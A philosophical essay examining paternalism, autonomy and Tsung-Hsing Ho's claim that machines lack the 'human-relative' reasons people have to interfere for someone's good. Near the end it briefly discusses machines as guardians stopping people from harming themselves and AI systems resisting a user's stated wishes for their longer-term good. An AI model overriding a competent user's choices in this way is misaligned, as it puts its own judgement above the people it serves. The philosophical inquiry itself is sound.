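# Human-relative reasons and interference with a person's autonomy by machines

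## Autonomy, paternalism and reasons for action

Paternalism is interference with a person, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. Examples include a friend hiding someone's cigarettes and a state requiring drivers to wear seat belts. Since John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), philosophers have argued about when such interference is permissible and what is wrong with it when it is not. They could mostly assume that whoever interfered was a person or an institution run by people. Machines that act without human direction at the time challenge that assumption. They also raise a narrower question about cases where a person and a machine could each stop someone from harming themselves, which is whether it matters morally which of them does so.

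In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho argues that people have a kind of reason to interfere with one another that certain machines lack. These machines behave as well as a good person would, but have no feelings, consciousness or sense of self. Ho therefore rejects what he calls the equivalence thesis, the natural expectation that there is no moral difference between two agents who behave alike. Judging this argument requires an account of what paternalism is, why it might be wrong, and how reasons for and against it combine.

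### What counts as paternalism

Most of the literature starts from Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism, which Kyle van Oosterum (2024) sets out as three conditions in *Paternalism and Exclusion*. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only because it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Autonomy here means a competent person's control over their own choices and life. In van Oosterum's example, Frida wants to eat fried chicken, but her local government taxes fried food because it is worried about its residents' health. All three conditions hold, yet it is not obvious that the government does anything wrong. Dworkin intended the definition to identify a kind of act while leaving open whether such acts are wrong.

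Philosophers have disputed each condition. Some versions of the definition require that the interference go against the person's will. Daniel Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, thinks this is a mistake. Suppose that Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who would be upset to find out but has never considered the possibility. Sabina treats Ernest paternalistically even though he has no will on the matter for her to oppose. Requiring only that consent be absent avoids the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism allows that different analyses may suit different cases, such as one for doctors and patients and another for bans on unhealthy food.

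A machine can act paternalistically even if it has no motives. The condition about the person's good is the most difficult to apply to machines because it seems to require a motive, but Dworkin's wording, as Ho quotes it, covers interference "defended or motivated by" a claim that the person will be better off. A defence of the interference that appeals to that person's good is therefore enough to meet the condition.

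Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not fully voluntary. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, gives the example of someone about to drink antifreeze, mistaking it for a sports drink of the same colour. Grabbing the bottle stops the person from doing something they never really chose to do. Hard paternalism also interferes with informed, voluntary choices, as a seat-belt law does when a driver knows the risks and would rather not wear a belt. Some philosophers do not count soft paternalism as paternalism, and few object to grabbing the bottle.

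The boundary between soft and hard paternalism is less clear than these examples suggest. Joel Feinberg, who did most to develop the distinction, held that a perfectly voluntary choice requires competence and the absence of coercion, manipulation, ignorance and distorting circumstances such as strong emotion or time pressure. Hardly any choice meets all these conditions, so Feinberg asked only whether a choice is voluntary enough. In her survey *Recent Work on Paternalism*, Jessica Begon points out that a soft rationale can extend to stopping people merely to check whether they know what they are doing, or to banning an activity outright because many who take it up do so without much thought.

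A different distinction is between interfering with a person's means and interfering with her ends. Hiding a friend's cigarettes interferes with her means if she has said she wants to give up smoking, because it overrides how she pursues her own goal. If she likes smoking and has no wish to stop, it interferes with her ends, because it replaces her idea of a good life with someone else's. Some writers also use "soft" and "hard" for this contrast, which causes confusion because the two distinctions are independent. A friend who wants to quit may still smoke while fully informed about tobacco and under no pressure from anyone. If her choice is voluntary enough, hiding her cigarettes is hard paternalism about means.

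### Infringement and insult

David Enoch argues that when paternalism is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes autonomy. He discusses a case from Jonathan Quong in which a friend asks for a loan and the lender is sure, with good reason, that the friend will spend it on drugs. Enoch thinks the lender ought to hold this belief if the evidence supports it, but that acting on it is wrong because the friend's life is his own to decide about, even if he decides badly. Autonomy can also come under pressure when no one uses force or withholds anything. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch finds a tension with autonomy in even the best cases of nudging, the practice of arranging people's options so that they tend to pick a particular one.

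Seana Shiffrin and Quong hold that paternalism is wrong because it insults the person subjected to it. For Shiffrin, someone acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for another person's, on the assumption that theirs is better, in a matter that is legitimately the other person's to control. The act need not be coercive. Refusing to help a neighbour put up shelves is paternalistic if the reason is that he ought to learn carpentry and will not do so without a push. Nor does the act have to aim at anyone's good. Shiffrin includes the conference-goer who interrupts a questioner to put the question more eloquently. Few philosophers accept a definition that broad. Quong requires that the act aim at the person's good and that it be motivated by a negative judgement about their reasoning, willpower or control of their emotions. Acting on such a judgement treats an adult, at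 least temporarily, as a child.

The insult account fits cases such as a relative repacking one's suitcase, but Begon reports two objections from Peter de Marneffe to it as a general theory. First, governments routinely substitute their judgement for that of citizens, as when they set speed limits, and nobody takes this as a special affront. Second, thinking that someone may choose badly need only imply that they are open to the errors everyone makes. The autonomy account also has difficulties. It seems odd that respecting a person's capacity to run their life should require others to let them destroy it, and a seat-belt law hardly threatens anyone's standing as an independent adult.

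It may be a mistake to choose between distrust and the limiting of autonomy as the objection to paternalism. George Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, treats them as separate objections, either or both of which may apply in a given case. Tsai thinks paternalism between friends and relatives hurts because of the distrust. When governments are paternalistic, people mainly mind losing choices they care about.

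The autonomy and insult accounts treat interference by machines differently. On the autonomy account, someone whose drinks cabinet is locked by a machine has the same complaint as someone whose husband locks it, because both lose the same amount of control. But a machine without attitudes does not distrust anyone, so the insult account, taken alone, seems to make interference by a machine less objectionable than interference by a person. This is the reverse of what Ho wants to show. A defender of the insult account could reply, following a suggestion of Nicholas Cornell's, that paternalism depends on what an act expresses and not on the motive behind it. A locked cabinet can express a low opinion of the drinker even if a machine locked it. That reply is plausible, though it leaves open whose opinion the cabinet expresses.

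### Kinds of reason

Ho describes the difference between people and machines in terms of normative reasons only. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, whether or not the agent thinks of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a motivating reason is one that the agent takes to favour the action and that guides them in acting.

Ho's main illustration is a drowning girl whom only her father and a stranger can reach in time. Both swim well. The father will probably jump in without deliberating, so he may never consider that he is a good swimmer, but that fact is still a normative reason for him to go in. Because a normative reason can apply to someone who never considers it, Ho can speak of a machine's reasons without attributing a mind to it. A machine that could save the girl and did nothing would be at fault because it failed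 to do what the facts required, even if it could not reflect on those facts.

Most reasons in this debate are pro tanto, meaning that they have some weight but other reasons can outweigh them. A promise to meet a friend still counts for something when one breaks it to help someone hit by a car. Michael Cholbi (2016) similarly describes the objection to paternalism as powerful but not necessarily decisive. On this view, there is always a reason against a paternalistic act, but the act may still be right.

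The drowning girl example also shows the difference between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. One can state an agent-neutral reason without mentioning who acts. Anyone on the bank who can swim has such a reason to save the girl, because she will die unless someone swims out to her. Only her father has the agent-relative reason that she is his daughter. Both he and the stranger may save her, and perhaps both must, but other things being equal the father's reason is stronger. Bystanders could fairly criticise him if he waited to see whether the stranger would go in first.

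So far the two men differ only in the strength of their reasons. Ho then changes the case so that this difference affects what each must do. Both are now doctors on the way to their patients, and they know each other well. The stranger knows that the father can easily save the girl and will not hesitate, and the father says that he can manage alone. The stranger may now have no obligation to go in, though the father still has one.

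The girl in the example is not refusing help, so respect for her choices gives nobody a reason to stay on the bank. Paternalism, however, always involves a reason not to interfere. Ho assumes, for simplicity, that two agent-neutral reasons bear on every paternalistic act: the person's welfare, which favours it, and the person's autonomy, which opposes it. If those were the only reasons, it would not matter who interfered. If it does matter, that has to be because of an agent-relative reason. The familiar ones, like a father's, belong to particular people in particular relationships. Ho proposes that there is also a human-relative reason, which people, including strangers, have towards one another by default.

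### Weighing and exclusion

Van Oosterum defends the view that reasons of welfare are weighed against reasons of autonomy, and refines it with what he calls modifiers, facts that change the weight of a reason without being reasons themselves. For example, if a passer-by needs help, that is a reason to help her, and the fact that nobody else is around gives that reason more weight without being a further reason. In the same way, the amount of welfare at stake can strengthen the case for interfering, and the importance of the choice to the person can strengthen the case against. Van Oosterum suggests that the closeness of the two parties may be another modifier.

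Other philosophers think that a competent person's choice excludes considerations of that person's welfare rather than outweighing them. They model this on Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some other reason. In Raz's example, a banker named Ann must decide on an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the arguments, but it is not a reason for or against the investment.

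Groll argues for exclusion using two patients. Bob has had a stroke and needs minor surgery to place a feeding tube. He understands the risks and benefits, thinks the operation is not worth it, and refuses. Carl needs the same tube and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, does not understand the risks, and believes in conspiracies about his doctor. Carl's refusal still matters, because forcing surgery on a frightened man is bad for him, and this may be enough to settle the question. If it is, Groll calls Carl's will substantially decisive, meaning that it weighs most in a calculation of what is good for him. Bob's will ought to be structurally decisive, meaning that it works as an order and excludes the question of what would be good for him.

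Now suppose that Bob's doctor leaves him alone, but only after weighing the benefits of surgery and finding that his reluctance outweighs them. She did what he wanted because he wanted it, but Bob could still resent her for treating his refusal as evidence about his welfare when the decision was his to make. This is the best argument for exclusion, because it is hard to explain what she got wrong using the weighing model.

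In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Kalle Grill (2010) attacks the exclusion model, which he describes as preventing certain reasons from being weighed at all. In one of his cases, adapted from Mill, a calm, intelligent, well-informed person is about to cross a bridge. An onlooker with the same information has thought harder about it and correctly concludes that the bridge will collapse. The walker's choice is less than fully voluntary only because of one small miscalculation. If it is still voluntary enough, the model excludes her welfare as a reason to intervene, and the onlooker must let her fall. Feinberg would answer that the standard for "voluntary enough" rises with the risk, but Grill replies that this standard takes her welfare into account indirectly.

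Another of Grill's cases involves no mistake about the agent's own good. A performer wants to attempt a dangerous stunt, which puts her own health at some risk and also carries a small risk to a passer-by. Grill gives no figures, but suppose that her liberty counts 10 against stopping her, while the danger to the passer-by counts 8 in favour and the danger to her own health counts 3. The reasons for stopping her total 11, so she should be stopped. If her voluntary choice excludes her own welfare, only the 8 remains and the stunt goes ahead. Counting her welfare at half its strength gives 9.5, which is still less than 10. This result is strange because the performer may agree that the danger to her own health is a good reason to stop her and that 3 is the right weight for it, and disagree only about the passer-by.

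Grill adds that exclusion gives too much importance to a threshold. Young teenagers care about running their own lives, yet almost everyone thinks we may weigh their liberty against their welfare, and it is unclear why the method should change for adults. A threshold also means that making a choice very slightly more voluntary could turn an interference from clearly right to clearly wrong. Grill concedes that a sliding scale would remove these jumps, because welfare would count for less as the choice became more voluntary. He recommends this scale to his opponents as the better version of their view.

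Van Oosterum raises a more fundamental dilemma. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson about Tom, a competent young man who wants to kill himself over a passing disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he had hoped to take home. Tom even expects that he would change his mind. Most people think it right to stop him. If autonomy excludes considerations of welfare altogether, it is hard to see how stopping him could be right. If enough welfare can defeat the exclusion, then autonomy is just one more consideration to be weighed, though usually a heavy one. Weighing easily explains why it is right to stop Tom, since the rest of his life is at stake and the choice means little by his own lights. These objections count strongly against absolute exclusion, but they do less to explain away Bob's resentment. Van Oosterum answers that the valuable exercise of autonomy is what deserves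 protection. This requires other people to judge whose choices are valuable, which is close to what Bob was complaining about.

Exclusion also comes in two versions. As van Oosterum reads them, Enoch and Groll hold that it is wrong to be *moved* by a competent person's welfare against that person's will. Jonathan Parry holds that the person's refusal stops their welfare from *justifying* the interference. Ho's machines have no motives to criticise, so only the version about justification applies to them directly, and that version also leaves least room for a case like Tom's. An engineer could imitate the version about motives by building a machine that drops a person's welfare from its calculations after a competent refusal, but whether to build it that way depends on what justifies interference.

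If autonomy is weighed against welfare, a reason that people have and machines lack might decide a close case, so that a person may interfere where a machine may not. If a competent refusal instead excludes reasons of welfare, strengthening those reasons makes no difference. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, make the same point about couples and friends: someone may have a far stronger duty than a stranger does to promote a partner's welfare, yet reasons of welfare may still be excluded.

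The limited scope of exclusionary reasons offers one way around this. Raz imagines a man who promises his wife to decide about their son's education solely on the basis of the boy's interests. The promise excludes many other considerations, but not justice to other people. A competent refusal might likewise exclude reasons of welfare but not a reason with another source, such as the relationship between the two people. Whether a human-relative reason could survive a refusal in this way depends on its source.

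## What a human-relative reason is

Ho traces human-relative reasons to the interpersonal relationships that people take part in by default, even before they have met. Taking part in these relationships gives people reasons to show each other concern.

### Strawson's participants

P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), asked whether blame and punishment would still make sense if determinism were true (roughly, if earlier causes fixed everything people do). He approached the question through the feelings of people who deal with each other directly. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but contempt provokes a resentment that the accident does not. Likewise, a benefit calls for gratitude if someone intended it for you, but not if it was a by-product of some other plan. Resentment and gratitude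 are reactive attitudes, which are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show.

These attitudes rest on a demand that others show some goodwill or regard, or at least no ill will or indifferent disregard. How much people expect depends on the relationship. Strawson's list of relationships includes relatives, colleagues, friends, lovers and "chance parties to an enormous range of transactions and encounters". Strangers are therefore participants too, which is essential to Ho's argument.

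Strawson contrasted participation with what he called the objective attitude, which means seeing a person as something to manage, treat, train or cure. You can fight or negotiate with someone you see this way, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him. People take this attitude towards small children and some people with severe mental illness. They can also take it towards anyone for a while, to rest from the strain of involvement or to work out a policy. Strawson thought that nobody could keep it up towards everyone, because people did not choose their commitment to ordinary relationships and cannot give it up. He compared this commitment to the habit of learning from past experience, which nobody adopted because of an argument. People can criticise particular attitudes, for example by pointing out that someone had pushed the man who trod on your hand, but they cannot step outside the whole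 practice and ask for its justification.

To get from these feelings to reasons, Ho relies on Gary Watson's essay *Peter Strawson on Responsibility and Sociality* (2014). Watson observes that sentiments are ways of valuing, and that to value something is to take certain considerations as reasons. Someone who values a friendship, for example, treats the friend's illness as a reason to visit. Because the commitment to the reactive attitudes runs through all of human life, Watson thinks it partly defines "what counts as reasons for feeling and acting".

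Ho's derivation starts from the premise that people are participants by default. Participants expect goodwill from one another, and this expectation partly determines what they have reason to feel and do. So when one person sees another in trouble, he has a reason to show goodwill and offer help that suits her needs. This human-relative reason is pro tanto, every human moral agent has it, and according to Ho it remains in force when she declines the help.

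The weakest step in the argument is from people treating something as a reason to its being one. Ho wants normative reasons, but Watson's premise is about what people treat as reasons. Men who valued their honour once treated an insult as a reason to fight a duel, but their sentiments did not make it a good reason to kill. Strawson could answer that people criticise duelling from inside the framework, while the demand for goodwill is part of the framework itself. This answer defends a very general reason to treat others with some regard, but it gives much less support to any particular view of what regard requires. Whether regard ever requires interference is the kind of question that people argue about inside the framework.

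### A mother, a doctor and a stranger

Ho begins with an ordinary agent-relative reason. James is seven and so overweight that his health is in danger. His mother, Mary, takes him to see a doctor, David. James's welfare is a reason to force him to lose weight, and his autonomy is a reason not to. Both reasons are agent-neutral, so they apply equally to Mary and David. Only Mary has the further reason that James is her son, and this might permit her to do what David may not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that welfare counts 5, autonomy 6 and motherhood 2. David should then leave James alone, because autonomy outweighs welfare by 6 to 5. Mary may force him, because welfare and motherhood together count 7.

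The arithmetic may be the wrong way to describe what being a mother contributes. Parents have authority over what a young child eats, which could be why Mary can impose a diet while David can only recommend one. If so, the example still shows that it can matter who interferes, but the explanation does not apply to strangers, because no adult has such authority over an adult stranger.

Ho's example of a human-relative reason involves two strangers, Jane and Charlie. Jane falls on some stairs. She is not seriously hurt, but she is in pain and cannot get up for the moment. Charlie sees that she needs help and walks away without any sign of sympathy, and Jane resents it. Ho thinks Charlie probably had no obligation to help, since Jane would manage on her own, but he did have a reason to show concern or even lend a hand. Because he ignored that reason, Jane had a reason to resent him.

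A simpler explanation of Jane's resentment is that she was in pain, anybody has a reason to relieve pain, and Charlie did nothing. To separate the two explanations, suppose that another passer-by is already helping Jane up and Charlie could add nothing useful. If he steps over her legs without a glance, she may well still resent him, although he has left her no worse off. She minds his indifference, just as someone whose hand is trodden on minds it more if it was done with contempt. This suggests that people owe one another some sign of regard as well as useful help, and Ho seems to be right about that much.

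In the other version of the story, Charlie does come over, and Jane waves and says that she can get up by herself. Ho says that Charlie might still give her a hand and tell her he is glad to help, and that his reason as a participant could justify this even though it goes against her will. But Ho adds that whatever a human-relative reason favours has to suit the relationship and the circumstances. Once Jane has declined, it would be less appropriate for Charlie to pull her up, though it would not be inappropriate for him to say that he is concerned and ask again. Jane must also keep her reactions within reasonable limits. These limits leave Charlie able to do little more than offer a second time. Ho sets them to answer the worry that human-relative reasons would license harassment.

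### From concern to interference

A second offer is hardly paternalism on Dworkin's definition, since Jane can refuse again. It might count on Shiffrin's broader definition if, by asking again, Charlie substitutes his judgement of her condition for her own. Pulling her to her feet would clearly be interference, but Ho calls that act less appropriate. The example therefore supports a reason to express concern, but Ho's wider argument depends on a reason to interfere.

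One could close the gap by saying that interfering is sometimes the only adequate way to show concern, but this would count the person's welfare twice. Suppose a man walks onto a frozen lake, knowing that the ice is thin, and keeps going when a stranger calls to him. If the stranger could catch him by the arm, merely calling again seems a poor sort of goodwill. It seems inadequate because the man may die, and his welfare already counts as an agent-neutral reason for stopping him. Goodwill may still add something, since a stranger who could watch the man drown would strike most people as cold and not merely as mistaken about the balance of reasons. If so, it is hard to measure how much goodwill adds, and Jane's fall does not help.

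A more serious difficulty is that Ho's participants expect respect from one another as well as goodwill, and respecting a competent adult usually means accepting her refusal. The framework that gives Charlie a reason to offer help therefore also gives him a reason to stop offering it, and the derivation does not establish which reason is stronger. Strawson makes the difficulty worse for Ho by counting handling people in their own interest among the ways of dealing with them without personal involvement. Overriding a competent adult for her own good thus looks like a move from the participant attitude to the objective one. Strawson did say that the two attitudes do not entirely exclude each other, so someone might plead with a friend, argue with her, and finally take her car keys while remaining a participant throughout. Even so, pleading and arguing are clearer examples of participation than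 taking the keys.

*The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility* (Beglin, 2024) supports the same view with a more exact account of participation. Beglin complains that Strawson never specified what kind of involvement he had in mind, and that later philosophers mostly studied resentment and related attitudes instead of the attitude underlying them. One possible account, which Beglin draws from Pamela Hieronymi's work, is that other people's conduct matters to us because it affects how strongly our community holds certain values. Beglin thinks this account focuses too much on the effects of what people do and too little on their agency. Beglin proposes instead that participants treat one another as "normative interlocutors". What a person does expresses a view of what matters, and that view can personally challenge or affirm the people around them.

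Beglin's account explains both complaints Jane could make in the stairs example. When Charlie walks past, he treats her pain as unimportant. If he hauls her up after she has said no, he treats her answer as unimportant, and she can resent that too. Someone who doubts her answer has a reason to ask again. Beglin's account thus supports the modest response Ho recommends and favours talking to Jane over interfering with her.

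If Groll is right that a competent refusal excludes reasons of welfare, a human-relative reason might still apply after the refusal, because it comes from the regard that participants owe each other and not from the benefits of helping. But it is a reason to treat the person who refused with regard, and forcing help on her rarely does that.

### Where choice comes in

Human-relative reasons exist between people whether or not they choose them. Charlie never agreed to have anything to do with Jane, but he cannot get rid of his reason by preferring not to be involved. Jane does not cancel it by waving him away either, though her refusal changes which responses are fitting. Choice can affect how strong the reason is, since people choose their friends and Ho accepts that its strength varies with the relationship. People can also end a particular relationship, which Strawson mentions as a way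 out when the strain becomes too great. But even if two friends become strangers, they are still participants.

According to Ho, machines are not participants by default because they lack feelings. A human-relative reason becomes available to a machine if and only if a person chooses to establish a relationship with it. The choice affects only the person who makes it, so a machine has no human-relative reason towards someone who sees machines as mere instruments, like cars or computers, even if many of his neighbours have befriended theirs. Ho likens the difference between a chosen relationship and a default one to the difference between adopting a child and having one by birth.

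This makes the name awkward, because a machine could then have a human-relative reason. It also conflicts with Ho's plainer statements that machines cannot have such reasons. The consistent version of the claim is that people, but not machines, have these reasons by default.

### Human, person or someone who cares

Ho describes the source of the reason in several ways that are not equivalent. People have it "qua human", or at least those capable of moral agency do. Machines lack it because they are not persons. Ho had already given this explanation in *Reflection on the Moral Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2020). Machines also lack it because they have no reactive attitudes. When a stranger stops a man from killing himself, Ho takes the human-relative reason to mean that she acts out of care for him.

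The example of Jane's fall shows that Charlie's reason to help her does not depend on his caring about her. He feels nothing for Jane, so if only people who cared had the reason, he would have none, and Jane would have nothing to resent. Now suppose that Charlie helps Jane up only because his employer is watching. He has the same normative reason as a kind passer-by and, outwardly, does what it favours. His motive is worse, and Jane would think less of him if she knew it, but his motive does not determine what he had reason to do.

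Ho says that a disloyal husband who no longer loves his wife may have a weaker reason than her loyal friend to interfere for her good. That is plausible for marriages, because love and loyalty are part of what a marriage is, and losing them weakens the relationship. It does not apply to Jane and Charlie, whose relationship never included affection.

A person can also care about someone without taking the participant standpoint toward them. Parents of a three-month-old baby care about it intensely, but as Beglin points out, they relate to it mainly as a being to look after and shape, which is closer to the objective attitude. When a young child hurts another at daycare, her parents may worry about how they are raising her without resenting what she did. Mary probably puts James on a diet with a similar attitude. If so, her reason does not come from the participant standpoint, and strangers'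 reason is not a weaker version of hers.

Ho needs it to matter whether the one who *acts* is human. Jeff McMahan, in *Our Fellow Creatures*, reports the view that membership of the human species itself confers a moral status, and so gives reasons to all moral agents. Even if this is true, it does not help Ho, because those reasons come from the humanity of the person affected. Any machine that counts as a moral agent would have them as much as Charlie does.

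In *What Is It to Wrong Someone?*, Michael Thompson (2004) considers views on which both parties matter, and asks what puts two agents in a position to wrong one another. Under the rules of chess, the agents are the players. Under ancient Roman civil law, they were Roman citizens, so a foreigner could not sue a Roman in the city's own courts. For morality, Thompson considers three answers: that they share a social practice, which he attributes to Hume; that they share the human form of life, which he attributes to Aristotle; and that they are both persons, which he attributes to Kant. He suspects that none of these answers works.

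Thompson's example of "twin humans" helps test the appeal to humanity. They live on a distant planet and are exactly like us in their inner constitution, but belong to a different species. On the Aristotelian view, a just person's moral relations extend at most to other human beings. So if Jane were a twin human who had just arrived on Earth, she would have no claim on Charlie's concern when she fell, and he would have none on hers. This is hard to believe, since she would feel his indifference exactly as a human Jane would. Ho's argument explicitly exempts machines that are persons, so Ho cannot accept it either.

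The appeal to a shared practice is also too narrow. Thompson imagines two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps who have developed identical rules of private law by accident. When two of them meet and go through the ritual of making a contract, they have not made one, because they do not belong to a single system. If human-relative reasons worked like this, Charlie would have none towards a visitor from a society that had developed separately, however similar its manners.

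The appeal to practice also raises a worry about people whom existing practices exclude. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) discusses objections to Strawson's exclusion of people he would have called insane or mentally disordered, a group that includes many neurodivergent people. Jules Holroyd argues that his approach cannot easily accommodate their standpoints, because it makes moral responsibility depend on existing practices. If those practices determine who is a participant, it is hard to see what basis an excluded person would have for objecting that her exclusion is wrong.

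Requiring reactive attitudes raises a similar problem. Strawson thought these attitudes come as a set: resentment on one's own behalf, indignation on behalf of others, and guilt or a sense of obligation about one's own conduct. He said anyone with one or two of these and no trace of the rest would have to be "a moral idiot or a saint". The saint never resents anything, but other people's troubles move her and she feels bound to help. If she passes Jane on the stairs, she surely has the same reason to stop as anybody else, so a capacity for resentment cannot be necessary for having the reason. Jane doesn't need that capacity for others to have a reason to help her, either. If she were the saint, a bystander could still be indignant on her behalf when Charlie walked off.

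A person who behaves well but has no reactive attitudes is a harder case. Ho's restriction to humans "capable of moral agency" does not settle it, because Ho defines moral agency by behaviour, so acting well is enough. By that standard, this person and Ho's machines are both moral agents. If having a human-relative reason depends on feelings, neither has one, and Ho must give up the claim that all human moral agents do. If it depends on being human, this person has one but the twin human does not.

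That leaves personhood, which faces an objection from Samuel Scheffler. As Vandieken (2022) explains in *Moral friends?*, Scheffler distinguishes standing in some relation to a person from having a relationship with them. Being taller than someone is a relation and gives no reasons, whereas friendship is a relationship because it joins two particular people with a shared history. Jane and Charlie seem to have only a relation, that of both being persons. The possibility of a relationship isn't enough either. In one of Vandieken's examples, two people who got on well at a party hope to become friends. When she goes into hospital, he has a reason to visit, but she would have no grounds to blame him if he stayed at home. Jane does blame Charlie, so Ho needs them to be in a relationship already.

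Vandieken replies that fellow citizens have reasons towards one another although most of them never meet, so a shared history is not needed. On this view, all rational beings are connected because they are all vulnerable to attitudinal injury, the harm that other people's disregard can do. Friends are vulnerable in this way too, which is why Vandieken thinks the bond between strangers is more than a mere similarity, such as being the same height. This fits Jane's case well, because being ignored hurts her even when she needs nothing from Charlie.

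Jane's vulnerability alone explains why others owe her regard, but not why a machine would not owe it to her too. To explain that, Ho can add that only a being with attitudes can give or withhold regard. A delivery robot that rolls past Jane fails to help her but does not snub her. The most defensible version of Ho's idea is therefore that the reason belongs to any being who can show regard for others. The saint and the twin human have this reason, and so does the indifferent Charlie, provided Charlie can feel regard. Ho's machines do not have it, and people who cannot feel any regard for others may lack it too. "Person-relative" would be a more accurate name, if being a person includes this capacity. This version also creates a difficulty for what Ho says about choice, because nobody can give a machine attitudes by choosing to have a relationship with it.

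### A reason that everyone shares

If everyone has human-relative reasons, it may seem odd to call them agent-relative. But a reason can apply to everybody and still be agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of egoism, the theory that each person has reason to promote his or her own welfare. The theory covers everyone, yet it gives each person a different aim. What matters is whether the principle behind the reason has to refer back to the agent. Compare two principles about an agent, *p*:

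- If an act would relieve someone's pain, *p* has a reason to do it.
- If an act would show goodwill to someone with whom *p* has an interpersonal relationship, *p* has a reason to do it.

The condition about pain does not include *p*, so that reason is agent-neutral. The condition about goodwill does include *p*, so that reason is agent-relative, even if *p* has an interpersonal relationship with everyone alive.

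Every reason depends in some way on what the agent is able to do, since nobody has a reason to do what only someone else can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this dependence aside as trivial, so it is not enough to make a reason agent-relative. This raises a difficulty if human-relative reasons belong to whoever is able to show regard. Jane's fall might then be an agent-neutral reason for anyone to show her concern, and having attitudes would only put Charlie in a position to act on it, as being able to swim puts someone in a position to save a drowning child.

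On Derek Parfit's version of the distinction, an agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, while an agent-relative one gives different people different aims. Suppose that two other people will comfort Jane only if they see Charlie ignore her. If all that mattered were that Jane receive goodwill, Charlie ought to ignore her, since kindness from two people is better than kindness from one. Yet she could be grateful to them and still resent him. His reason is agent-relative in more than a trivial way, because it is about how *he* treats her and their kindness does not satisfy it.

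Oddly, this reason still does not distinguish one stranger from another among people. Lerm (2013), in *The agent-relative/agent-neutral distinction*, argues that philosophers use the distinction in two senses, which she calls hetero-/homogeneous and dependence/independence. On a natural reading of these labels, a human-relative reason is homogeneous among people, because they all have it, but it still depends on how the agent stands to the person affected. This may be why nobody needed the concept earlier. As Ho says, while every moral agent was human, it made no practical difference whether a reason was agent-neutral or human-relative. The difference starts to matter when a moral agent that lacks the reason could act in a person's place.

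## The argument that interference by machines is harder to justify

### Agents without minds

A moral agent can lack human-relative reasons only if something can be a moral agent without having feelings. Many philosophers deny that this is possible, because they think a moral agent must understand moral reasons and respond to them, perhaps emotionally. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders instead proposed a "mind-less morality" that covers software, animals and organisations as well as people.

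Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features by which someone chooses to describe it. To be an agent under that description, it must respond to stimuli, change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. They call the ability to change state without a stimulus "autonomy", which is unrelated to a person's control over her own life. They define morality as a threshold on the observable features. Suppose a machine in a care home learns the residents' routines and hands out their pills. If the observable features are the doses it gives, the threshold could be the safe daily dose. The machine is then morally good if it never exceeds that dose and evil if it ever does, whatever goes on inside it.

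Whether an observer can distinguish a machine from a human depends largely on which features the observer picks. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), by Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, uses the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between human moral agents and computers. Someone who records only the doses cannot distinguish the machine from a devoted nurse, but someone who also records what each feels about the residents can.

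Ho adopts a behaviourist conception of moral agency without claiming that it is correct. Under this conception, anything that produces effects people can judge right or wrong is a moral agent, which seems to include earthquakes. Ho replies that this is a problem for behaviourists, and that the argument concerns only agents able to act as well as people do.

In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a way to identify such agents. Their Moral Turing Test adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its performance from a human's. In the moral version, a machine counts as a moral agent if people cannot tell its conduct from that of a morally good human. As Ho describes the test, a machine can pass in one area at a time. A self-driving car, for example, passes as a driver if it drives just as a good human driver would. A machine that passes in every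 area of daily life is a whole moral agent.

Language models have long done well at matching human verdicts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Aharoni and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of university students, although *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes this to the style of the answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar question whether matching human judgements is an adequate measure of moral competence, because a machine might reach the right verdict without reasoning well. If Ho is right, a machine could also reason well about what a good person would do, do exactly that, and still act wrongly.

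### The equivalence thesis

Some philosophers expect machines to become morally better than people. Machines would then set the standard in the Moral Turing Test, and people might study their conduct as Go players study the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. Machines might also act as guardians, stopping people from harming themselves or doing wrong. Ho points out that even preventing wrongdoing can be paternalistic, if acting well is part of a good life. Designers of AI systems already face a mild form of this problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about AI systems that support human flourishing, discusses when such a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of the user's longer-term good.

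The equivalence thesis holds that people and machines in the same circumstances have the same moral reasons. It supports the natural thought that a machine that behaves as well as a good person may do whatever a good person may do. But the thesis does not follow from behaviourism, which is a claim about which things can be moral agents, not about what counts as a reason. Ho notes that behaviourists ignore psychology when they ask who is a moral agent, but still have to consider a patient's happiness when they ask whether an interference is justified. The feelings of the one who interferes could matter in the same way.

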